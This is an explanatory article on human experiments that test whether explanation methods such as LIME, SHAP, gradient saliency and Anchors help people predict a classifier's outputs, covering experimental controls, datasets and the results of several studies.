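# Which explanations help people predict a classifier? Human experiments with LIME, Anchors, prototypes and other explanation types

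## What a simulation experiment asks people to do

A simulation experiment measures how well people can predict a machine-learning model's output. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. One classifier might take a person's census record and output whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, while another might label a sentence from a film review "positive" or "negative". Developers build a classifier by adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers. An accurate classifier can still be opaque, because nobody can look at thousands of fitted numbers and see why a particular record was classified as "over $50,000".

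In this research, an explanation is anything a person can read or look at that is meant to show how the classifier arrived at its output. It might be a list of weighted words, an if-then rule, a similar past case, or a few sentences of prose. Local explanations concern a single prediction, and global ones concern the model's overall behaviour. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) wrote that there were hundreds of techniques for weighting words and other input features, and complained that few researchers had checked whether the weights help anyone understand a model.

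A simulation experiment asks people to predict a classifier's output, which can differ from the correct answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which compared five kinds of explanation, used a sentence from a film review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The review was favourable, but the classifier output "negative", so a person who answered "positive" would be right about the review but wrong about the classifier. Answers are scored only on whether they match the classifier's output, and simulation accuracy is the share of a person's answers that do.

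The usual definitions come from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They thought that researchers mostly judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted experiments instead. The most convincing experiment would test explanations with people doing real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. That is slow and expensive, so they also proposed simplified tasks for lay people, including simulation.

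Simulation is an imperfect measure of understanding. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue in *Anchors* that a person who is often confidently wrong about what a model will do can hardly claim to understand it. But someone with a low score may still have learned something. Arora and colleagues point out that people may pick up a few of a model's tendencies (for instance, that the words "my family" push a hotel review towards "fake") without being able to work out how those tendencies combine to produce an output.

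### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person gets an input and has to say what the model outputs for it, "regardless of the true output", as Doshi-Velez and Kim put it. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues print a record from an income table that describes a married man aged 29 to 37, a high-school graduate in a blue-collar private-sector job, who works 40 hours a week or less and has no capital gains. A person given this record would have to say whether the classifier outputs "over $50,000". It did, with a probability of only 57%.

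Hase and Bansal ran their forward test in four steps. Participants first studied 16 examples, each shown with the correct answer and the model's output but no explanation. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

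Counterfactual simulation starts from an input whose output the person already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what would have to change in the input for the model to output something else. Hase and Bansal found this hard to do at scale, so they edited the inputs themselves and asked people what the model would output for the edited version. For example, their movie-review classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," as negative. Participants made a set of these predictions with the true label and the original output in view, then repeated the set with an explanation of the original output added.

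A program made the edits, swapping words for others with similar meanings or, in the income table, changing one to three columns at random. Some of the results were phrases no reviewer would write, such as "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend these odd inputs by arguing that the model has to output something for them too. That seems fair, but participants' sense of how reviews normally sound helps them less here than it would with real text. Arora and colleagues later returned to something closer to the 2017 proposal and had participants make the edits.

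Most of the experiments with human participants date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are small by 2026 standards. Hase and Bansal's income classifier, for example, was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. But researchers still use the before-and-after scheme. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions about a passage, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to language models' explanations of their own outputs.

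### Four controls

A simulation test can easily measure the wrong thing. Hase and Bansal combined four design choices to prevent this, and say their study was the first to use all four.

Hase and Bansal kept the test items separate from the explained items because some explanations include the classifier's output. For example, LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs near one input, shows a predicted probability along with a list of weights. A participant who sees that probability while predicting the same input can copy it. Hase and Bansal count three earlier studies that explained and tested on the same items. In their forward test, the explained examples are different from the test inputs and are no longer visible when people predict. In their counterfactual test, the explanation stays visible, but it concerns the original input, whose output participants already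 know.

Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned from 16 examples once the explanations were taken away and they had to start predicting. Arora and colleagues gave one test item after every two training items, so that people had less to remember.

A test also needs a baseline without explanations, because people can already predict a classifier fairly well without them. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted the model's output on 62.67% of the movie-review items and 70.74% of the income items, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers who tested people only after showing them explanations, and found 70% accuracy on the income items, might conclude that the explanations had helped when they had added nothing.

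The baseline can come from the same people before they see explanations or from a separate group that never sees them. Hase and Bansal used the same people and attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. That claim is slightly too strong, because by then participants had also read the learning examples twice and seen the test items once before. The experiment had no group that repeated everything without explanations, so it couldn't measure the effect of repetition. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate control group, although the people in the two groups may differ.

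Balancing the items prevents people from scoring well just by knowing the true labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of inputs and the experimenter draws 100 test items at random. A person who knows nothing about the classifier but always gives the true label will match it on about 90 of them. The experimenter could mistake this competence at the task for an excellent understanding of the classifier. If the experimenter instead picks 50 items the classifier gets right and 50 it gets wrong, the same person, still giving the true labels, scores 50%.

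The general case is easy to write down for a task with two classes. Let *t* be the share of items on which the person gives the true label and *r* the share on which the model does. The person matches the model when both are right or both are wrong, so if their mistakes are unrelated:

simulation accuracy = *t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*)

With *t* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, this comes to 0.86. With *r* = 0.5, it comes to 0.5 whatever *t* is, so being good at the task no longer helps. Hase and Bansal's classifiers were right on 80.93% of the movie reviews and 83.49% of the income records, so a participant who always gave the true label would have got those scores on an unbalanced test.

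Hase and Bansal balanced the outputs too. Correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives each made up a quarter of the items, so always answering "positive" would also score 50%. This matters particularly for income, because about three in four people in the full census file earn $50,000 or less, and a participant who knew only that could otherwise do well by answering "no" every time. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's output.

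A classifier that is wrong on about one income record in six is wrong on half the items in a balanced test. Because the test contains a much larger share of the model's mistakes than ordinary use would, a person's score on it doesn't estimate how often they would predict the model correctly in practice.

The remaining control is to make people answer every item. Suppose a participant answers only 20 of 100 items and gets 19 right, a score of 95%. If the participant had to guess on the other 80, about 40 guesses would be right and the score would fall to about 59%. So when people may skip items, an explanation that applies to very few cases can look much more useful than it is. Participants in the Anchors study could choose "I don't know", while Hase and Bansal required an answer every time. In their slides, they mention a penalty for abstaining as an alternative.

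There is a case for letting people pass, since it seems harsh to mark an explanation down for an input it has no bearing on, and it is useful to recognize when one doesn't know. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies language models, measures precision only on questions whose answer follows from the explanation. Deciding which questions those are was difficult. For instance, annotators disagreed about whether an explanation that compared lifespans settled the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" when it gave no lifespan for either animal. A study that lets people pass must at least report how many items they answered.

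### Change and confidence intervals

The main result of a before-and-after test is the change in simulation accuracy, in percentage points, after people see explanations. A group that goes from 60% to 66% has a change of 6 points. When the baseline is a separate control group, researchers report the difference between the groups instead.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers compute from their data by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeats of the experiment. If a change of 4 points has an interval from −5 to 13, the data are compatible with a useful gain, no effect, or a modest loss.

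Hase and Bansal would print that interval as 9, meaning 9 points either way. They calculate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing participants and items from the ones they have, recomputing the change each time, and measuring how widely the results spread. They redraw both because 32 answers from one person aren't independent. Most of their intervals for the change reach 8 to 13 points either way, so they would usually fail to detect a real 5-point gain in accuracy from an explanation.

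### The recurring datasets

The income records come from *Adult* (1996), a dataset in the public archive of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with 14 columns such as age, education, marital status, occupation and weekly hours. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants already have ideas about who earns well, and those ideas are partly right. The model has probably learned some of the same patterns, which may be part of why the baseline on income items was so far above 50%.

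The recidivism records appear mainly in the Anchors study. They come from *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980*, a dataset by Schmidt and Witte that covers people who left the state's prisons in those years. The columns describe each person's background, including schooling and involvement with drugs or alcohol, and the classifier predicts whether that person will be re-arrested.

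For movie reviews, researchers often use single sentences from the website Rotten Tomatoes. The *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* on Hugging Face, a company's site for sharing datasets and models, lists 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences, which matches the 10,662 excerpts in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Most readers can easily tell praise from complaint, so *t* is high and an unbalanced test would mostly measure how well people read.

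Hotel reviews are the opposite case. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected 400 genuine five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. They obtained 400 fake ones by paying online workers a dollar each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a convincing review. Three students tried to tell the two kinds apart in a sample of 160 reviews, and were right on 53.1%, 56.9% and 61.9% of them. The researchers later added 800 negative reviews, half of them fake, bringing the full collection to the 1,600 described in Aston University's *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022).

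Arora and colleagues trained two classifiers on this collection, and both were right nearly 90% of the time. They chose the task because people are bad at it and so bring few preconceptions that could influence their predictions of the model. Trying to guess the true label helps little here. If a person identifies it 60% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, the formula for simulation accuracy gives a match on only 58% of items.

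## Feature weights: LIME, SHAP and highlighted words

A feature weight is a number that measures how strongly one feature of an input, such as a word or a table column, pushed the classifier towards or away from a class. Researchers also call these numbers attributions. Participants usually see them as a short list of words with scores, a bar chart, or the text itself with some words in colour.

A person could use weights to predict a classifier's output in two ways. For a new review, they could remember which words had large weights in earlier reviews and look for them. If they instead see an edited version of a review whose weights are shown, they could check whether the edit removed a heavily weighted word and work out how that would change the total. Both approaches need a weight computed for one text to hold for a somewhat different one, and how well it holds depends partly on the method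 that produced it.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so people can apply it to any kind of model. For a text it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted or blanked out.
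2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it outputs for one class, say "positive".
3. Score each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy that lacks one word will count for more than a copy that lacks half of them.
4. Fit a linear model that estimates the recorded probabilities from the words that are present, and allow it only a handful of words.
5. Show those words with their weights.

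For a table, the copies have altered column values instead of missing words.

In symbols, let *z* be a copy, *z′* the list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy still contains, and *f*(*z*) the classifier's probability for it. The linear model *g*(*z′*) starts from a baseline and adds the weights of the words that are present. LIME looks for the baseline and weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

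Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over all the copies. π(*z*) is the closeness score from step 3, so a gap between the linear model and the classifier adds more to the sum when the copy resembles the original. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, in practice usually a limit on the number of words with non-zero weights.

### Predicting an edit from LIME's weights

Hase and Bansal limited LIME to five words per text. For the film review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", which the classifier labelled "negative", participants saw these numbers:

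| Part of the explanation | Value |
|---|---|
| look | +0.15 |
| best | +0.10 |
| teenagers | −0.08 |
| they | −0.12 |
| cynical | −0.18 |
| Baseline | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.41 |

The total is LIME's estimate of the probability of "positive". It is below 0.5, which agrees with the classifier's output. Replacing "cynical" with a neutral word removes the −0.18 and raises the total to 0.59, so a reader would predict that the output flips to "positive".

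To make that prediction, the reader has to assume that the classifier is additive, so that "look" still contributes +0.15 without "cynical". They also have to give the new word a weight of zero. Finally, they need LIME's total to be accurate to within 0.09, the distance between 0.59 and 0.5. LIME fitted its linear model to many altered versions of the sentence, so its error on any one of them may be larger than that.

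Participants actually saw a harder edit, which changed "cynical" to "crass" and "serious" to "deliberate". "Crass" is hardly neutral, and the explanation gives no weight for it. If its weight is above −0.09, the total exceeds 0.5 and the reader should predict a flip, but if it is as negative as the weight for "cynical", the total stays at 0.41. "Serious" had no weight in the list, but "deliberate" might have one. So the reader has to guess how the classifier treats "crass", much as they would have without the explanation. Hase and Bansal don't report the classifier's output for this edit.

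The effect of some edits is easier to predict. In another of their reviews, the word "bothered" had a weight of −0.44 and the total was 0.14. The edit replaced "recognizably", which had a weight of +0.08, with "intimately". Removing "recognizably" lowers the total to 0.06, so "intimately" would need a weight of more than 0.44 to raise it past 0.5 and flip the output. If the weights are right, a reader can predict "no change" with some confidence.

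LIME's weights can mislead people about how an edit will change the classifier's output. For the sentence about "a bittersweet film", which the classifier rated positive, LIME's baseline was 0.91 and none of its five words had a weight larger than 0.04 in either direction. The edit changed three of those words. Removing their weights still leaves a total above 0.8, so anyone adding up the weights would predict "positive" again, but the classifier's output was "negative". Hase and Bansal think LIME had failed to find the words that the original output depended on.

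### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", which also gives every feature a weight for one prediction. The weights come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output.

Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time and noting how much the output moves as each arrives. A word's contribution depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For a text of *n* words, the weight of word *i* is

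φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

With two words there are only two orders. Suppose a classifier outputs these probabilities for the review "not funny" and its parts:

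| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| funny | 0.9 |
| not funny | 0.2 |

Adding "not" first lowers the probability by 0.1, and adding "funny" next lowers it by another 0.2. In the other order, "funny" raises the probability by 0.4 and "not" lowers it by 0.7. Averaging over the two orders gives "not" a weight of −0.4 and "funny" a weight of +0.1. The starting value of 0.5 plus these weights equals 0.2, the output for the full text.

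These weights are correct, but they would mislead a person who subtracted them to predict the effect of an edit. Subtracting the +0.1 weight of "funny" from the sum gives a predicted score of 0.1 for the review without that word. The classifier actually outputs 0.4 for "not" alone, so removing a word with a positive weight raises the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a feature's contribution to a prediction from the effect of changing that feature, and calls confusing the two a major source of misreading. Participants in a counterfactual test need to know the effect of a change, but the weights they see are contributions.

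SHAP has a guarantee that LIME lacks. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) summarizes Lundberg and Lee's main theorem: among methods that add up feature weights, only one has the properties of local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the weights add up to the model's output, as they did for "not funny". Missingness means that an absent feature gets no weight, and consistency means that a feature's weight can't fall when a change to the model makes the feature contribute more.

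Exact values take a lot of computation, however, because a 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets of words. Software therefore has to approximate them. Kernel SHAP, a common version, combines LIME's linear fit with Shapley values. The approximations assume that features are independent and that the model is linear, but real language routinely violates both assumptions.

### Gradients and attention

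Gradient saliency requires access to the network's internals. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. Some versions use the overall size of the gradient as the word's score, and others multiply the gradient by the word's own numbers. Integrated gradients adds up gradients at a series of points between a blank reference input and the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used 50 such points and notes that a single gradient describes only infinitesimally small changes, while no edit to a text is that small. The paper also tested attention highlights, which are based on the coefficients some networks use to mix information from different words.

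The methods often highlight different words. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify IMDb film reviews, then marked the top tenth of the words under each method. LIME's selection shared between 11% and 16% of its words with each of the other methods' selections, compared with 10% for a random selection. The closest pair, integrated gradients and a related method called layer conductance, shared 49%. So two people who study the same classifier with different methods could reach quite different conclusions about which words affect its predictions.

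### Experiments with the explanation in view

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, had online workers guess a classifier's output, rather than the correct label, for a text with the highest-scoring words highlighted. Workers could score well because the highlights explained the same prediction they were guessing and revealed the answer. Nguyen mainly wanted to know whether such guesses agree with cheaper automatic tests, which delete words in order of weight and measure how much the prediction weakens. The two agreed moderately, and other factors also affected people's judgements.

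*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested explanations of small convolutional networks, which classify a text by picking out short runs of words. One network sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and another sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. The study had 367 participants for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts. The abstracts group were mostly graduates and postgraduates in relevant subjects.

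In the task closest to simulation, participants saw the three words or phrases that a method had picked as the strongest evidence for the network's output, but not the document itself. They then said which class the document most likely belonged to. An answer that matched the network's output scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a mismatch scored −1 or −0.5. Participants averaged 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts with LIME's words, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 with random words. They still averaged 0.64 in both datasets with LIME's words on documents that the network had misclassified, so they weren't just identifying the true class.

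That effect is much larger than any in the tests with hidden explanations, and much of it comes from the design of the task. LIME selects words because they push towards the output, so somebody who reads "broken", "refund" and "awful" can name the output without knowing anything about the network. The task also used only outputs for which the network's confidence was above 90%. The result does show that LIME picks words whose ordinary meaning fits the output, which some methods fail to do. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers, averaged 0.26 on the abstracts when it showed single words and 0.44 when it showed short phrases. Random phrases scored 0.29.

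Another of their tasks asked participants for a document's true class when the network's confidence was below 70%. Participants saw the network's prediction, its probabilities, and three pieces of evidence for and against, again without the document. With LIME, they averaged 0.50 on product reviews the network had classified correctly and −0.45 on those it had misclassified, so the two scores nearly cancel out. Random words produced similar scores, 0.53 and −0.43, so people seem to have followed the network regardless of the evidence. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni print a review of a kitchen tool for which LIME's top evidence for "positive" was the word "comfortably". The customer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably", but a reader who sees only the one word cannot know that.

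Some experiments ask people to choose the better of two models instead of predicting an output or a true label. In the original LIME experiments, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts who used LIME could tell which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had people compare a well-trained network with one whose training had been cut short. On product reviews, no explanation method did significantly better than random highlights. Participants tended to prefer whichever explanation contained more text, and they marked down fragments that were cut in odd places.

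Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a much larger test of this kind on tabular data, with 796 online workers. Participants compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. In each of ten trials, they saw bar charts of both models' feature weights and chose which model would be more accurate on New York listings. One group saw SHAP weights and a placebo group saw random ones. Other groups saw the weights of ridge and lasso regression, two simple linear models that people often regard as interpretable without further help.

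SHAP users were right 61.6% of the time and the placebo group 54.8%. That overall difference hides a lot of variation:

| Weights shown | 19 numeric columns | With 8 more columns |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random weights contain no information, so 60.2% is surprising. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which was the right answer in six of the ten comparisons. If so, the same strategy explains some of SHAP's 69.5%, and the fair comparison is with random weights on the same data. By that comparison, SHAP was about 9 points better on the wider table and 3 points better on the narrower one. On the wider table, people did worse with the ridge weights than with random ones. The number of features in the chart, from 1 to 19, made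 no detectable difference.

### Experiments with the explanation hidden

Hase and Bansal's participants had to predict the classifier's output on new inputs without seeing explanations, and LIME produced no clear gain on movie reviews. Pruthi and colleagues thought that the 16 or 32 examples in that study were too few to learn from, so they gave people more. Each of 30 online workers received 60 movie reviews. On 40 of the reviews, workers saw a BERT model's output and highlighted words. They then predicted the model's output on the other 20, without highlights. Because the model was right on 93.5% of ordinary reviews, the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half.

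The workers were in three groups of about ten, which saw highlights from LIME, highlights from attention, or random highlights. Simulation accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With such small groups and large differences between individuals, a gap like the one between random highlights and LIME would arise about a third of the time even if the type of highlight made no difference. The study therefore doesn't show that random highlights are better, but it also provides no evidence that LIME or attention helps.

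A worker who always gave the review's true sentiment would have scored 50%, so all three groups either learned something about the model or shared some of its mistakes. The random group's score suggests that workers could do this without useful highlights, just by reading reviews next to the model's outputs. A group with no highlights would have made this clearer, but the experiment didn't include one.

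The attention highlights did contain information about the BERT model that a learner could use. Pruthi and colleagues also trained other neural networks to imitate the model, using a procedure designed to exploit highlights that were available during training and hidden at test. After 1,000 examples, one such network agreed with the BERT model on 91.5% of new reviews when trained without highlights, 93.9% with attention highlights and 91.3% with LIME's highlights. The researchers doubted that people could learn from highlights this way with only a few fixed examples, and suggested letting them query the model instead. Arora and colleagues, including Pruthi, tried this in the hotel-review study with LIME, integrated gradients and other explanations.

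Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested LIME, SHAP and Anchors on three classifiers that label a document as written by a human or a machine. As with fake hotel reviews, people have little idea beforehand which words such a classifier might rely on. The documents were 50- to 150-word answers to questions, written by people or ChatGPT. The classifiers labeled 99%, 92% and 74% of the documents correctly. The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and most had never worked with explanation methods.

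The procedure followed the four steps of Hase and Bansal's forward test, so participants saw no explanations while making their predictions. They were told to predict the detector's output, not the true author.

Schoenegger and colleagues made the task easier by pairing documents. For each document that participants studied, the test included one with a similar explanation, so what they learned from the first was reasonably likely to apply to the second. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for one detector, which gives twelve people per kind.

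| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | "Will help me predict" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −9.7 | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.5 | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +2.3 | 2.84 |

Only the fall with LIME was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Schoenegger and colleagues report it as 13.12% of the starting score. Their test compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. It treats each person's 18 answers as if they came from 18 different people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. But accuracy fell in the LIME groups for all three detectors, by about 11, 11 and 7 points.

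The study does not fully apply the four controls. The test documents were balanced between the detector's "human" and "machine" outputs, but not between its correct and incorrect ones. The detector is right 99% of the time, so a participant who recognizes ChatGPT's style can match the detector's outputs without understanding how it works. That may be one reason why accuracy was around 70% to 75% before participants saw any explanations. The study also had no group that repeated the predictions without explanations. The comparison between methods is more reliable than any single before-and-after change, because practice and tiredness should have affected all three groups about equally.

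The Anchors arm tested a cut-down version of the method. An anchor is an if-then rule, for instance that a document containing "delve" gets the label "machine" in 70% of cases. With default settings, the software often failed to find a rule for a document within an hour, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the required precision to 75% and limited the number of altered documents the software could try for each candidate rule. The resulting explanations did not help participants, who rated them the least useful of the three types. It is unknown how Anchors would do with stricter rules on these detectors.

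The researchers suspect that LIME's format made people worse at predicting the detector, since LIME showed ten words while SHAP scored every word in the document. LIME may also have picked the wrong words. In one automatic check, the researchers shuffled sentences from human and machine documents together, ran the detector, and looked at whether the top-scoring word came from a sentence of the class that the detector had output. It did in 69.2% of cases for SHAP and 54.6% for LIME, which is slightly below the 56.5% for random scores. Because each LIME run draws new randomly altered copies of the document, its scores barely agreed across five runs on the same document, and participants who relied on its ten words would often have learned from noise.

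Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Anchors was almost as unstable from run to run and did not lower accuracy much on average. Participants rated LIME highest on all three questions about each explanation and tended to agree that it would help them predict the detector, so they may have relied on it more. The Anchors group mostly thought their rules were useless, and may have ignored them and predicted much as before.

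## If-then rules: the Anchors experiments

LIME's weights hold near one input, but readers can't tell from the weights how far that region extends. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with two short film reviews. In a review that calls a film "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight because the word helps produce the output "positive". A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to push the output toward "positive" again.

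The proposed solution to this problem is the anchor, an if-then rule such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the classifier outputs 'positive'". A reader can check whether a new review meets the conditions, and therefore whether the rule applies to it.

### Precision and coverage

An anchor explains the classifier's output *f*(*x*) for one input *x*. Let *A* be a rule that *x* meets, and let *D* be a way of generating altered inputs *z*. The rule's precision is

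prec(*A*) = E[ 1 if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise 0 ], with *z* drawn from *D*(*z* | *A*)

where E stands for the average and *D*(*z* | *A*) generates only inputs that meet the rule. Precision is therefore the share of those inputs that get the same output as *x*. To count as an anchor, a rule needs a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95.

Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet the rule:

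cov(*A*) = E[ *A*(*z*) ], with *z* drawn from *D*

where *A*(*z*) is 1 if *z* meets the conditions and 0 if it doesn't.

*Nothing Else Matters*, a workshop paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), gives an example from the Adult census income data. The classifier predicted "at most $50,000" for one person, and the anchor was "education at most high school". To estimate the rule's precision, the program takes whole rows from the dataset, sets the education column so that each row meets the condition, and runs the classifier on the results. If the classifier predicted "at most $50,000" for 960 of 1,000 rows, the estimate would be 96%. Some of these rows describe unlikely people, such as a university professor who never went beyond high school, so the rule's precision on real records may differ somewhat from this estimate.

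For text, the program keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. All the altered texts are variations on one sentence, so the precision figure may not apply to other reviews. Every variation on "This movie is not bad" that meets the rule has "not" directly before "bad". A new review that calls a film "bad and not even funny" also contains both words, but the program didn't use texts like that to measure the 95% precision.

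The downloadable software works differently again. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) explains that, by default, the software replaces words with a placeholder for "unknown word" and looks for the shortest rule, because coverage can take a lot of computation to calculate. For one positive restaurant review, the paper shows an anchor made up of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with 97% precision and 12% coverage.

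### Searching for a rule

A record with 12 columns allows 4,096 combinations of conditions, and each would need many runs of the classifier to test. The program avoids most of this work by building a rule one condition at a time:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input meets.
2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one condition that *x* meets, such as "never married" or "education at most high school".
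3. Generate altered inputs that meet each candidate, run the classifier on them, and estimate the candidate's precision with a margin of error.
4. Generate more inputs for the candidate with the highest estimate and for the rival that could still turn out to be better, until any remaining difference between them is small.
5. Keep the best candidate. Stop if its precision is above the threshold even at the low end of the margin of error. Otherwise, add another condition and repeat.

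Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier outputs "at most $50,000" for 76% of all altered records, so the empty rule has a precision of 76%. Adding "works 40 hours a week or less" on its own raises the precision to 82%, "never married" to 93%, and "education at most high school" to 96%. If the margin of error on the 96% is small enough, the program stops with the education condition as the whole rule. If education had reached only 94%, the program would have kept that condition and tried adding each of the others to it.

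This version can't undo a poor early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a beam search in their experiments, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round instead of one. It also carries on after finding a rule that passes, in case another has greater coverage. In symbols, it looks for the rule with the largest cov(*A*) for which

P( prec(*A*) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ set at 0.05, the probability that the rule is precise enough should be at least 95%. Extra conditions can only reduce coverage, so the search drops any candidate that covers less than the best rule so far. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of *x* has perfect precision. Each explanation in the 2018 paper took a few seconds to a few minutes, though the search was often far slower on the detectors of machine-written text described earlier.

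Lopardo and colleagues worked out which words Anchors should choose when the classifier adds up a score for each word. To a good approximation, it takes the words that push hardest towards the output, in order, until the rule is precise enough. For such a classifier, an anchor lists much the same words as a set of feature weights would, and also shows that these few are sufficient. When the classifier is very confident, though, many short rules can be precise enough, and the software picks one at random, so two people who ask about the same review may get different rules.

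### Using a rule to predict

In forward simulation, a person checks whether the new input meets the rule's conditions. If it does, they predict the rule's output. If it doesn't, the rule doesn't justify predicting the opposite output, though that may be tempting. The conditions are sufficient for the output but may not be necessary. For example, the education rule covers people with a high-school education or less, so it doesn't imply that the classifier outputs "over $50,000" for graduates.

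The same limit affects counterfactual simulation. If an edit leaves the rule's conditions intact, the person can predict that the output will stay the same, but if it breaks a condition, the output may or may not change. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the anchor for a review of "a bittersweet film" was the single word "bittersweet". Their edit replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. An anchor can therefore never support a prediction that the output will change, and half the edits in their test changed it.

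Rules also become less useful when the classifier is close to giving a different output. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with the married blue-collar worker described earlier, for whom the classifier only just output "over $50,000". Almost any change to his record changes the output. His anchor predicts "over $50,000" if a person is from the United States, has a low capital loss, is white, is a husband, is married, is aged 29 to 37, is male, is a high-school graduate and has a blue-collar occupation. This rule uses nine of the record's 12 columns, so it applies to very few other people.

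Two of the nine conditions look redundant, since a husband is normally married and male. They may be there because the program can create a husband who is female or has never married when it fixes "husband" and copies the other columns from another person's row. The classifier's output for such a record may differ.

A rule this narrow does show that the record is close to the classifier's dividing line. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be the better choice in such cases, because it at least shows which columns push the prediction in each direction.

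### Simulated users

Before testing people, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote programs that applied explanations by fixed rules. They trained three kinds of classifier on each of three datasets: Adult income, recidivism, and Lending Club loans. One program used a single anchor to make predictions only for test records that met its conditions. Another applied the weights from a single LIME explanation to every test record, however different it was from the one LIME had explained.

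The anchor program's precision was between 93.4% and 99.7% across the nine combinations of table and classifier, while the LIME program's was between 65.7% and 81.0%. But the LIME program answered every item, and the anchor program answered few. For a fairer comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues let a third program use LIME only when the weights gave a probability above some cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that its precision matched that of anchors. These are the results for the classifier built from 400 decision trees:

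| Table | Precision, anchor | Precision, LIME on every record | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, LIME at matched precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Recidivism | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Lending | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

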